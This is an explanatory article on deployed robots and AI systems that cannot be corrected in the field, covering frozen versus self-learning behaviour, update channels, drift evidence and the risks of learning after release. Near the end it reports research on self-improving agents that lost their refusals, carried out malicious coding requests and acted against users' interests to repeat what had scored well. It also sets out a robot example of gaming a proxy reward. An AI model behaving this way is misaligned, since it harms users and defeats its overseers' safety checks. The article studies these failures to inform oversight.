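# Machines that cannot be corrected in the field: fixed oversight and learning after deployment

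## What does it mean that a machine cannot be corrected in the field?

Some robots, vehicles, medical implants and spacecraft behave in ways learned from data, and run for years in places where their manufacturer cannot reliably reach them. When that behaviour is wrong, or becomes wrong, who can correct it depends partly on how the manufacturer built the machine, whether the manufacturer is still in business, and whether the machine can change its own behaviour after release.

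In an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 rolls out several times a day to prompt Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the robot as a pilot project of a laboratory at the nearby University of New Hampshire, so people who understand it are close at hand. In a hypothetical case, a similar robot works in a care home, but its maker has closed and the maker's servers are off. The robot still runs because its software is on board. One month, the staff notice that it has almost stopped offering a resident water at midday, although nobody at the home has changed its settings.

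### Where learned behaviour sits

Some of the robot's behaviour follows rules that a programmer typed in, such as "return to the charger when the battery falls below a fifth". A technician can find that line and edit it. Other behaviour is learned, meaning that it comes from parameters or memories acquired from data. For example, whether a mumbled reply counts as a yes depends on a neural network's weights, the many numbers that training adjusted, and no single weight holds a rule about mumbling that a technician could edit.

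Nor are the weights the only place to look. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that improve themselves after release, write the state of a deployed robot as

$$s_\tau = (\pi_\tau, \Phi_\tau, \mathcal{M}_\tau, \mathcal{W}_\tau, \mathcal{B}_\tau)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that turns sensor readings into movements, $\Phi$ is perception, $\mathcal{M}$ is memory, $\mathcal{W}$ is the workflow that breaks a job into steps, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the software's model of the robot's own body, including calibration and the condition of its sensors and motors. Memory here includes a skill library, meaning a store of routines that the robot can call up again, such as how to open one particular cupboard.

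These parts change at different speeds. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, a proposal for governing robots that keep learning, picture weights that drift slowly, memories of particular episodes that turn over fast, and a skill library that grows in steps. (This is a sketch of a typical service life, not a measurement.)

A machine's behavior can change after release even if its weights do not. *Dejavu* (2025) starts with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements, and does not retrain it after release. Instead, the system stores the robot's experiences in a growing bank, retrieves one that resembles the present scene, and uses it to compute a small correction to the network's proposed action. *VLRLA* (2026) gets a similar effect by feeding a memory of earlier interactions and rewards into the model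 as it generates each action, also with every parameter fixed. An inspector who only compared the current weights file with the one from release day would miss any change in behavior that came from these memories.

A machine is frozen if its learned behaviour, wherever it is stored, stays as released until an authorised update replaces it. Medical regulators use the term "locked" for this.

### Acting and changing

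A frozen robot is still busy. It steers round a chair, waits for an answer, repeats a question more loudly. Nguyen and colleagues separate this from learning by describing two loops. In the fast loop, which runs on a scale of milliseconds to seconds, the state $s_\tau$ stays constant and the robot computes each action from its current input, $a_t = \pi_\tau(x_t)$. In the slow loop, over hours to months, accumulated experience $e_\tau$ produces a new state:

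$$s_{\tau+1} = \mathcal{E}(s_\tau, e_\tau, \theta_\tau)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the update procedure and $\theta$ stands for its settings, which a still slower process may adjust in turn.

The loops differ in whether they produce a lasting change. A robot that goes round a misplaced chair has only acted, but if it takes the long way round next week, before its cameras have picked up any chair, its behaviour has changed. Field learning is a lasting change that a machine makes to its own behaviour from experience after release. For what they call self-evolution, Nguyen and colleagues also require that the change come from experience and that the robot have its own mechanism for starting it, but persistence matters most for correction. If the care home's robot wiped its memory every night, it would return to its released behaviour each morning, and a bad lesson would last a day at most.

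The difference in speed also determines where people can be useful. Nobody can approve each movement of a robot arm. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes the same point about a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers have to build in the limits beforehand. For robots, the equivalent is a safety envelope, the set of states or actions that the machine may not leave. But when a change takes a week to form, a person has time to review it, if someone is available to do so.

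### Stop, restrict, roll back, replace

A correction is any outside act that ends unwanted behaviour. Corrections take four forms, which require very different things from the manufacturer. How much these requirements differ depends largely on design, so what follows describes the usual case.

Stopping the machine is easiest. The care-home staff can press the emergency switch, if the maker fitted one that works without a network, or pull out the battery. But the resident then loses all her other prompts as well. A milder option with a learning machine is to stop its slow loop while the fast one continues. Nguyen and colleagues include the power to pause the robot's self-modification among those that people should always keep. If the control for that pause is on the robot itself, the staff can turn a learning machine into a frozen one without anyone's help.

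Restricting means taking away part of what the machine may do. The staff could switch off the drinks round and give it to a nurse, or bar the robot from the kitchen. They can do this locally too when the settings are on the machine, but often they are not. *What happens to your smart home devices when the company vanishes* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that owners of Neato robot vacuums lost their app controls after the parent company began to phase out the cloud service in October 2025. When Belkin ended the cloud service for many of its WeMo smart plugs and similar gadgets, some that their owners had already connected to Apple's HomeKit kept working because their commands travelled over the home network.

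Rolling back returns the machine to an earlier version that worked. The staff can do this only if the robot has kept such a version and will load it without new approval from the maker. The saved version must also include the part that went wrong, since restoring last year's weights does not fix a bad entry in memory. Rollback fixes only faults caused by a change to the robot. If the fault was present at release, or arose because the surroundings changed while the robot stayed the same, the earlier version will have it too.

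Replacing means installing new behaviour, and it is the correction that is hardest to make without the manufacturer. It requires the training data, the tools, a way to test the result and usually a cryptographic key that the machine will accept. Testing matters because the learned parts depend on one another. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots in which one model plans and calls on a second model to carry out the movements. Updating only the movement model leaves the planner tuned to the old model's behaviour. The system therefore retrains the two in step, and adopts a new movement model only after checking that it has improved the skills it was trained for, which a care home could not do.

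Outsiders sometimes manage a partial rescue. Moxie, a talking robot for children, depended on its maker's servers, and heise online reported in *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* that the maker's insolvency would leave it a lifeless doll within days. According to Inc. Russia, the company's technical director then created OpenMoxie, an open-source project that let some owners move the software to other infrastructure. This restored the robot's existing behaviour for those owners, which is useful but much less than training and testing something better.

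The update channel is the route by which an authorised party delivers changes to a machine. It requires both the technical means (a connection, a server and a key) and someone legally entitled to use them, and losing either closes the channel. This can happen when a robotics company shuts down. Yicai Global, in *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026), counted at least 29 Chinese firms that had gone bankrupt, dissolved or ceased operating since 2025. The Singapore company Kabam Robotics, which had deployed more than 150 patrol robots by 2023, told customers that it would close on 20 November. Evan See reported in *Singapore security robotics firm Kabam to cease operations on Nov 20* that it was unclear what would happen to the robots.

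It is therefore rarely strictly true that a machine cannot be corrected in the field. Someone standing next to it can usually stop it, and perhaps restrict it, but cannot make it do the job properly again. The care-home robot is a harder case than Moxie because it keeps running, while Moxie depends on a server and stops responding when that server shuts down.

### Oversight and control

The staff in the example can watch the robot, count the cups and read its log, if it keeps one. This is oversight, which means observing what a system does, whether or not anyone steps in afterwards. Control is the power to act on the system. Manheim and Homewood, drawing on management research, define it as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and they argue that policy documents regularly confuse it with oversight. Their central claim is that oversight meant to prevent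 harm always depends on someone having control. For example, an alarm can prevent harm only if someone can act when it sounds.

When the maker's servers went offline, the home kept almost all of its oversight, but most of the control disappeared. People can also have control without oversight. A night nurse may have a working stop button, but the button doesn't help the resident if the nurse never learns about the missed drinks.

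Oversight can also lapse without any change to the machine. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This design is sensible as long as someone is there to notice, but that assumption fails if the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside. Manheim and Homewood advise operators to reassess supervision whenever the use changes, which requires operators to know what the original design assumed.

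### Four arrangements and two opposite errors

Whether a machine learns in the field and whether its update channel works are separate matters, and together they give four arrangements.

| | Working update channel | No update channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | Behaviour changes only when an authorised party sends a new version | Behaviour stays as the last update left it |
| **Learning** | Behaviour changes through experience, and an authorised party can also revise or reverse it from outside | Behaviour changes through experience, and only people at the machine can intervene |

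Machines in the field are ordinarily frozen between updates. Nguyen and colleagues find that most humanoid systems train offline and then stay static. Zhang and colleagues show that, between updates, a planner can learn to avoid tasks that a frozen movement policy does badly, but it cannot improve the policy itself.

Much current research is moving toward learning with updates. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) continually trains a shared policy on the experience a robot fleet gathers as it works. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools experience across 96 robots, which may run different versions of the policy while learning proceeds. So even with a working channel, knowing which fleet a robot belongs to may not be enough to tell which behaviour it is running.

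When a machine has no correction channel, usually nobody chose that arrangement. When the maker closes, a frozen robot stops getting updates and a robot that learns under supervision goes on learning without it, even if nothing inside either machine changes. An on-board memory like the one in *Dejavu* could keep filling long after the last engineer had left. A designer who allows field learning because the company can always reverse it is also deciding, perhaps unintentionally, what the robot will do once nobody can reverse its learning.

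One explanation for the missing glass of water is that the robot is frozen and the resident's voice has weakened since the last update. The speech recogniser now classes her quiet "yes" as a "no", and the robot rolls away. Engineers call this drift, meaning a change in the world, the users or the machine's body that makes the released behaviour fit less well. Nguyen and colleagues add that knowledge goes out of date and that people come to expect more of the robot.

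The other explanation is that the resident is the same and the robot's learning has changed it for the worse. For two weeks she turned down water at noon because her daughter was telephoning, and the robot stored these refusals as a general rule. Qin and colleagues give a more dangerous example of such overgeneralisation. "The glass shelf flexes, grip lower" is a harmless local lesson, but it becomes a hazard if the robot generalises it into permission to override its grip limits whenever it is uncertain.

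The two failures look alike from the corridor, but they need opposite treatments. Rolling back would fix the robot that learned a bad rule but would not help the one with the outdated recogniser. Further learning might adapt that recogniser to the resident's voice, but learning after deployment is also how the other robot acquired its bad rule. These examples are illustrations, not evidence of which error is more common or more serious, but they show why neither freezing every machine nor letting every machine learn can rule out both errors.

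The people involved also see different parts of the problem. The manufacturer usually holds the data, the tools and the key, but is far away or gone. The owner or operator, here the care home, sees the robot every day and has the switch, but generally cannot retrain anything. A regulator can set conditions before sale and demand action afterwards, but this is mostly oversight, and someone must be able to carry out what it demands. Bystanders, in a loose sense, are all those who live or work around the machine without authority over it. They include visitors, other residents and, in practice, the woman who is not getting her water. She has no account, no contract with the maker and no access to the log, and she may not be able to tell anyone that the robot has stopped asking.

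## What is lost by freezing a machine's behaviour at release?

How fast a frozen machine's performance falls as conditions drift has to be measured. Most of the measurements below come from hospitals, where software logs each prediction and what later happens to the patient shows whether it was right.

### Where drift comes from

The most obvious source of trouble is a change in the machine's surroundings. At Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, an algorithm maps nerve fibres in brain scans. Handwritten rules sent it the scans that carried a particular description. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the description changed, the rules stopped matching and the algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero. Support staff ran it by hand on request until the team had updated the rules. Retraining the algorithm would not have helped, because no images were reaching it.

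A robot's body changes too, and Nguyen and colleagues list wear, sensor drift and maintenance among the causes. As a hypothetical example, a gripper whose rubber pads have worn smooth may drop a cup at the force that used to hold it. Repairs can cause errors as well. If a technician refits a camera at a slightly different angle, every distance the robot estimates from its images shifts.

In the care home, the robot's users change when a resident's voice weakens, and also when she moves out and the next resident nods instead of speaking. The task changes when the home decides that, besides drinks, the robot should fetch walking frames, which it was never trained to do.

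These changes need different repairs. New pads fix the gripper, and an edited rule fixed Mayo's routing, both without changing learned behaviour. So freezing accounts for only the part of the loss from drift that new learned behaviour would have removed.

### How far frozen systems have declined

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. The study included only systems whose operators had not retrained them or changed their decision thresholds in that time.

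AUROC is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The calibration slope compares predicted risks with observed outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low ones understated.

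| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC from month 6 | Slope at validation | Slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The losses in ranking are modest, and for diagnostic support the confidence intervals overlap. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration fell sooner and further than ranking did. In the sepsis system's first six months, AUROC slipped from 0.80 to 0.79, while the calibration slope dropped to 0.86. A hospital that raises an alarm whenever predicted risk passes a fixed threshold would have been using inaccurate risk estimates, even though AUROC, the usual headline measure, had barely changed.

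Some of the initial drop may not be due to drift, because validation data are often cleaner than live data. But that difference cannot explain why three of the four systems lost a further 0.03 to 0.04 of AUROC between their first six months in service and the later period.

Kopanitsa also found that the loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing inputs than with changes in the patients. In the deterioration system, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for patient demographics. These are associations from a single-author study of one organisation, but they resemble the Mayo case and suggest that staff could have recovered part of the loss by repairing the data feed.

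None of Kopanitsa's systems had a retrained version to compare it with. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated that comparison in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. They took the records of 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital, in Australia, and replayed five years of them as if the model were in live use. The model estimated each child's chance of needing a bed from the details that nurses record on arrival. They trained one version on the first year's data and then froze it, and they retrained the others at intervals ranging from a week to three years.

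Adding up the day's probabilities gives a forecast of admissions, which averaged about 38 a day. The frozen version's forecast was off by 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 by 2024, mostly because it predicted too few admissions. The version retrained weekly was off by about 1.8 by 2024. The frozen version's ranking declined less than its forecast, with AUROC falling from 0.852 to 0.799, compared with a fall from 0.851 to 0.838 under weekly retraining. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly.

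Drift was modest until January 2022, then grew sharply as Covid-19 cases in Western Australia peaked. The retraining ran on a fixed schedule, with separate validation data each time, so the gap between the frozen and retrained versions measures the benefit of a working update channel, not how well a machine would do by teaching itself.

Other models have aged better. For *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a model on each year from 2008 to 2017 separately and tested all ten versions on patients from 2018. In predicting deaths, the version with the oldest data still reached an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.878 for the newest, and the best of them used data from 2013. But AUROC measures only ranking, and ranking can hold up while forecasts fail. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning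 hospital admission prediction*, another replay of emergency visits, a frozen model's AUROC averaged 0.875 over six years, slightly above the 0.860 of its training period, yet its bed forecasts were off by an average of 7.42 a day. (The error in training was 0.04, but that figure comes from data the model had already seen, so it flatters the starting point.)

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset they examined, but this does not mean that nearly every frozen system decays. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the figure is not an estimate of how many deployed pathology tools will get worse, and describes decline as a risk rather than a certainty.

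For robots, the case against freezing behaviour rests mainly on reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues argue that static policies lose value as conditions shift, but they also report that the field has no standard way of evaluating humanoids under continuous drift. The hospital figures are a poor substitute because robots and hospital models face different kinds of change. Joint wear doesn't affect a sepsis model, and a robot vacuum cleaner may never face a change like the arrival of Covid-19.

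### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fixed software can also face a new environment suddenly, when people reuse it in a different setting. This happened with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, with deadly results. Breaking Defense, drawing on a paper by the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, reports that much of Patriot's software for automatic firing came from Safeguard, an earlier programme for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. At that altitude, almost every radar contact would be hostile, and letting one through could kill millions. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, but its software was still biased towards firing.

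In 2003 a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. The Army then put the launchers on standby but left the fire-control computer in automatic mode so that crews could respond quickly. When a sensor glitch produced a false report of an incoming missile, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning that crews should prepare to fire. The order reconnected the launchers to the computer, which commanded them to fire, and a US Navy pilot was killed.

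Engineers wrote Patriot's rules by hand, so the case is no evidence about how well a neural network's learned behaviour works over time. It does show that fixed behaviour keeps the assumptions of the setting it was designed for, and that people who later take over the system may not know those assumptions. Breaking Defense reports that neither Army leaders nor Patriot's operators understood the bias.

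Learning in the field would have been a poor remedy. Patriot made 11 launches, two of which brought down allied aircraft, and that is far too few examples to learn from when each mistake kills people. The crews needed someone to tell them about the assumptions built into the software, and they needed a restriction that worked the way they thought it did.

### What learning in the field has gained

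The most striking results for field learning concern tasks that the machine never trained for. *EVOLVE-VLA* (Bai, Gao and Shou, 2025) started with a vision-language-action model that had learned one set of long tasks by copying human demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). The model had no success on a different set that involved handling unfamiliar objects. It then practised by attempting each task several times with some randomness in its movements. A second network scored how far each attempt had got, and the training procedure made the actions in the better attempts more likely. After this practice, the success rate rose from zero to 20.8%.

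The scoring is the difficult part, because nobody is there to tell a robot in the field whether it has succeeded. The scoring network compares the latest camera image with an earlier milestone image and returns a value $c$ between −100 and 100 for the progress made since. The system accumulates these values into an estimate $v$ of how much of the task is complete, in per cent:

$$v_i = v_{i-1} + (100 - v_{i-1})\,\frac{c_i}{100}, \qquad v_0 = 0$$

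Two milestones in a row with $c = 50$ raise the estimate to 50 and then to 75. Each reading moves the estimate by a share of the remaining distance to 100, so it cannot overshoot, and noise affects it less near the end.

All of this took place in simulation, on the LIBERO benchmark, and Bai and colleagues call the result preliminary. A model trained on one human demonstration of each task had a success rate of 40.1%, about twice that of practice alone, and fifty demonstrations gave 96.6%. Practice helped more when the model had already learned from one demonstration, raising its success rate to 70.0%. But demonstrations may not be an option for a machine its maker can't reach, since someone would have to record them and retrain the model. Bai and colleagues leave real robots to future work, partly because a robot that is still exploring could damage itself or its surroundings.

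*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, learns without changing the weights. A language model writes a program for the robot, reads a detailed log of what went wrong and repairs the program. If the repair works and a fresh copy of the agent can reproduce the success, the system stores the lesson in a skill library for later programs to use.

Qin and colleagues cite ASPIRE as raising success on unseen long tasks from 4% to 31%, but in the original paper the 4% is the result for a rival system that relied on reasoning and retries during the test. The like-for-like comparison is almost the same, since ASPIRE succeeded 4.7% of the time with an empty library and 30.5% with lessons from 90 other tasks. Its success rate was 13.7% after 25 tasks and 21.5% after 50, which is also consistent with a real effect of experience. These tests, too, were in simulation.

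Results on individual tasks sometimes differed from the average. On one version of a task with soup and tomato sauce, success fell from 78% with no library to 2% with lessons from 50 tasks, then recovered to 70% with lessons from 90. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ASPIRE checks each lesson only once, when adding it to the library, and that outdated or misleading lessons can reduce success on particular tasks.

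Further tests used a real two-armed robot. When its programmer, again a language model, was given the relevant skill from simulation, the robot lifted a can in 19 of 20 trials, up from 13, and opened and pushed a drawer in 11, up from none. In a separate session, the robot learned to solve a Rubik's Cube as it worked, and its average time per turn fell from about 17 minutes to about 3 over three episodes. A person scrambled the cube and reset the scene between episodes, so the robot was not yet learning unattended.

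Replacing the underlying language model also made a large difference. On one set of simulated tasks, with the same learning procedure and an initially empty library, the success rate was 56% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% with its newer Opus 5.5. Replacing the model requires an update channel. A robot without one could keep adding to its library for years and still fall well behind a robot that receives new models.

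### What freezing preserves

An engineer can test a frozen machine once and rely on the result for as long as conditions resemble those of the test. Its faults are also reproducible. If a frozen robot spills a drink, an investigator can load the same version on a test bench, feed it the recorded inputs, watch it make the same mistake and confirm that a fix removes it. If a robot keeps learning after the accident, the version that spilled the drink may no longer exist unless the robot saved a copy.

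Engineers can label a version of a robot's model with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights file. Qin and colleagues, who disclose that they have built their own system for governing robots that learn, point out that this label no longer identifies what the robot is running after the first field update to the weights.

A frozen fleet is easier to test than one that keeps learning, and the difference grows with the size of the fleet. A hundred frozen robots of one model all run the same version, so when a fault is found in one, the maker knows the others have it too. If each robot updates itself separately four times a month, the fleet goes through 4,800 versions in a year, and the maker can hardly test each of them as thoroughly as the first. The predictability of frozen systems is one reason why the US Food and Drug Administration's early approvals of medical AI typically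 covered locked algorithms.

Freezing helps researchers too. Kopanitsa could attribute the decline of the four clinical systems to the conditions around them because the systems themselves had not changed. Freezing also helps operators, at least in principle. Hawley argued that people need deep knowledge of an automated system to step in at the right moment. Patriot's crews lacked that knowledge even though their software did not change, and the crew of a machine that changes every week would have to keep relearning it.

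The argument's weak point is that a single test is enough only if later patients resemble those in the test data. All four of Kopanitsa's systems met their acceptance criteria before deployment. The results still held for the same software on the old data, but they became a poor guide to its performance on the next year's patients.

### A worked comparison

Suppose two identical robots lose contact with their maker for $T$ months. One robot's behaviour is frozen, and the other keeps learning. We can compare the harm in each case with a small model. The numbers below are illustrative, and harm is in arbitrary units.

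For the frozen robot, drift raises the monthly harm by $d$ each month. After $t$ months the robot is doing harm at a rate of $dt$, and the total is

$$\int_0^T d\,t\;dt = \frac{dT^2}{2}$$

Assume that the learning robot keeps up with drift perfectly. It makes $n$ updates a month, however, and each has a chance $p$ of introducing a lasting fault that costs $c$ a month. After $t$ months it has on average $npt$ such faults, so its expected total is

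$$\int_0^T npc\,t\;dt = \frac{npcT^2}{2}$$

With $d = 0.02$, $n = 4$, $p = 0.001$, $c = 10$ and $T = 12$, freezing costs 1.44 and learning costs 2.88.

Both totals grow with the square of $T$, so their ratio, $npc/d$, does not depend on $T$. It is 2 here whether the silence lasts one month or ten years. Learning would have the lower total only if fewer than one update in 2,000 left a lasting fault.

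Now suppose that someone on the spot, or the robot itself, rolls back each fault one month after it appears. A fault then costs $c$ once, instead of $c$ for every remaining month, and the expected total becomes

$$npc\left(T - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.04 \times 11.5 = 0.46$$

The calculation subtracts half a month because faults from the final month have not yet run their full course. The loss from learning is now less than a third of the loss from freezing.

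Local rollback therefore matters more than the length of the silence, $T$. If faults stay in place, a longer silence never changes which robot does better, but rollback can. Rollback doesn't have to be especially fast, since with these values the learning robot still does better if rollback comes within about 0.29$T$, or three and a half months in a year of silence. But someone or something has to notice the fault first, which can be slow. For Kopanitsa's diagnostic system, a confirmed diagnosis typically arrived two to eight weeks after the prediction.

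The model leaves out single catastrophic events. Its totals are averages that hide very different distributions. Every frozen robot incurs the loss of 1.44. Without rollback, about 95% of the learning robots get through the year with no lasting fault, but an average fault causes a loss of about 60. If a fault can kill someone within the first hour, rolling it back a month later does not help, and comparing averages is the wrong test.

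The model also treats each robot's faults as independent. When robots share what they learn, one bad update can reach the whole fleet at once. The expected cost per robot may be the same, but a care-home chain could lose all its robots on one day, with none left to take over. Frozen fleets also share whatever faults they had at release, and the model leaves out shared faults for both kinds of robot.

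The most generous assumption, that learning tracks drift perfectly, may not hold. ASPIRE's success on two of its ten long tasks stayed at zero however large the library grew, and a rollback may discard good lessons along with the bad one. If learning removes only a fraction $k$ of the drift, the learning robot also loses $(1-k)dT^2/2$. With rollback after one month, learning has to remove about a third of the drift for the robot to match the frozen one. Without rollback, even perfect tracking would not be enough at these values, because the faults alone cause twice as much loss as the drift.

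## What can go wrong when a machine keeps learning?

In the worked comparison, the case for learning depended on how often an update leaves a lasting fault and how soon someone notices it. Both depend on how the fault arises. The care-home examples below are hypothetical because researchers have studied harmful learning after release mainly in software.

### Losing a skill that the machine rarely uses

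Training a neural network on new data changes weights that its older skills also rely on. If the new data contain no examples of an older skill, the network can lose that skill because nothing in the training preserves it. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Emergency behaviour is especially at risk because a robot may go for months without needing it.

In a much simplified case, a single number $w$ sets how hard the care-home robot grips. The robot left the factory with $w = 25$ newtons, which was a compromise. Paper cups do best at 10, while steadying a walking frame when a resident stumbles takes at least 20. In the home, the robot handles cups every day and nobody stumbles, so each update moves $w$ a tenth of the remaining distance towards 10. After $n$ updates,

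$$w_n = 10 + 15 \times 0.9^n$$

The grip drops below 20 newtons at the fourth update and falls to 11.8 by the twentieth. The robot's record with cups improves throughout, so anyone judging it by its daily work would see only progress. A real network has many weights and can keep different jobs partly separate, so the loss is usually less complete and harder to spot.

The goal that Nguyen and colleagues set for a self-improving robot is its total usefulness minus two penalties, one for changing faster than anyone can verify and one for losing old skills. Under this goal, a large enough improvement in handling cups could outweigh a worse grip on the walking frame. They found in their survey that existing systems do not explicitly enforce a rule that safety-critical skills may never get worse. They also argue that some forgetting is necessary in a changing environment, which seems right, since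 a robot should forget where the kitchen door was before building work moved it.

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A machine that learns by trial and error needs a score, and the score usually stands in for something harder to measure. The home wants its residents to drink enough, but the robot can't measure hydration, so its maker has it maximise the share of offers that a resident accepts.

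Suppose the robot makes four offers a day, and the resident accepts them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. She drinks 2.7 glasses a day on average, and the robot's score is 67.5%. If the robot learns, as designed, to raise its score by dropping the two least popular offers, the score rises to 90% but she drinks 1.8 glasses a day, a third less than before.

Using a second network to score the robot, as Bai and colleagues did in their simulated practice runs, doesn't remove the problem, because the robot can learn to bring about any situation that the network wrongly rates as progress.

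### Data that the machine's own actions shape

A hospital model that predicts sepsis usually receives data showing whether it was right, but a robot may not, because its actions determine what it observes next. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives a small-scale example in which a gentle push can reveal how an object responds to force, but reaching for the object may hide it from the camera.

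Over weeks, the same effect can lock in a mistake. Suppose the robot offers water once a day at noon, the resident accepts 70% of the time, and the robot abandons the noon round after three refusals in a row. With a refusal probability of $q = 0.3$, the expected number of offers until a run of $r = 3$ refusals is

$$\frac{q^{-r} - 1}{1 - q} = \frac{37.0 - 1}{0.7} \approx 51$$

So on average the robot gives up within two months on a resident who usually says yes. After that it collects no more data about noon, and its log shows three refusals followed by nothing, which seems to support the decision. An occasional trial offer would easily fix this. Trials are much less attractive when the abandoned action is something like helping a resident down the stairs.

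### One incident and the wrong lesson

In the earlier example, the daughter's telephone calls led the robot to learn a false rule from two weeks of refusals. A robot can learn a false rule from much less evidence. Gao and colleagues describe a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The record of the attempt includes the outcome but not the cause. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, it may have used an unsuitable type of grasp, or it may have moved too late.

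If a robot misses cups because it moves too late, but learns to grip harder, it will still miss cups and will crush some of those it catches. Distinguishing a late movement from a weak grip requires data from the separate components, such as when the camera took the picture and when the hand closed. A robot that saves only "failed" or "succeeded" doesn't keep that data.

### A wrong model of its own body

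A robot holds its arm up with a force based on its estimate of the arm's weight. A carer hangs a laundry bag on the forearm for an afternoon, and the robot, which updates its body model from experience, adds the bag's weight to that estimate. When the carer takes the bag off, the arm jerks upwards.

This kind of error can also undermine protections that the maker never changed. The robot calculates the position of its hand from the angles of its joints and its model of the arm. If the model is wrong by 3 centimetres, a hand that is supposed to stay 10 centimetres from a resident's face may come within 7, even though the software correctly enforces the rule for the position it calculated. Nguyen and colleagues identify updates to the body model as a risk that current safeguards largely don't cover. Software agents have nothing equivalent to a body model, so research on them can't address this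 risk.

### Why old test results stop applying

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to justify claims about robot safety, ties every such claim to a particular system configuration, set of tasks, body and environment. It argues that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change".

Each kind of bad learning invalidates the test evidence in a different way. If the robot forgets a skill, its earlier pass on a test of that skill no longer holds. A faulty reward may leave every tested movement unchanged and alter only how often the robot makes it. Feedback and false lessons change which situations the robot gets into, so the test set no longer represents its daily work. With a wrong body model, the same command produces a different motion than it did in testing.

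Much depends on which changes count as material. If the robot learns that the cups have moved to another cupboard, the results of its brake test presumably still stand. But to rely on them, someone has to show that the update could not affect the braking, which is hard because, as Nguyen and colleagues stress, the parts of a robot's state are coupled. Gao and colleagues require validation of new weights before release, but a test procedure triggered only by new weights would leave new memories untested.

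Repeating the tests can take thousands of trials. If dangerous failures occur independently at a rate of 1 in 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $0.999^n$. That chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials, so a tester needs roughly 3,000 trials without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A robot that updates weekly would need that many trials every week, unless the tester can justify reusing some earlier results.

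### Misevolution in software agents

The most direct evidence about harmful learning comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied agents that improve themselves from experience. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks like writing code or answering customers. They call self-improvement that takes an unintended and harmful direction "misevolution", and they looked for it in four parts of an agent: the model's weights, the memory, the tools and the workflow.

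To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training, in which a model invents its own practice tasks and learns from them. Every model that trained on data it had generated itself became less safe. To see how this happened, they retrained two of the smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of safe answers tended to fall over the run, and such declines occurred even when the practice data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Before self-training, an agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards it did neither, which looks much like the forgetting described above. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

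The researchers tested the memory agent and the workflow agent on 160 instructions to write malicious code. The memory agent had first worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and drawn strategies from them. The workflow agent had spent 20 rounds rearranging its own steps to do better on harmless coding tasks.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused the instruction | 99.4% | 54.4% |
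| Memory | Carried it out successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | Refused the instruction | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | Carried it out successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The resulting workflow made three independent attempts and then combined them into a final answer. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and for a malicious request the most detailed answer tended to be the most harmful. A reviewer would probably not have noticed this from the workflow diagram.

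A second memory experiment covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past actions and feedback, and gave each to an agent along with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business by following what had scored well before. In one medical case, the agent reassured someone with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, no model acted this way in any case. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the 60% figure measures how models respond to misleading histories, not how often such histories arise.

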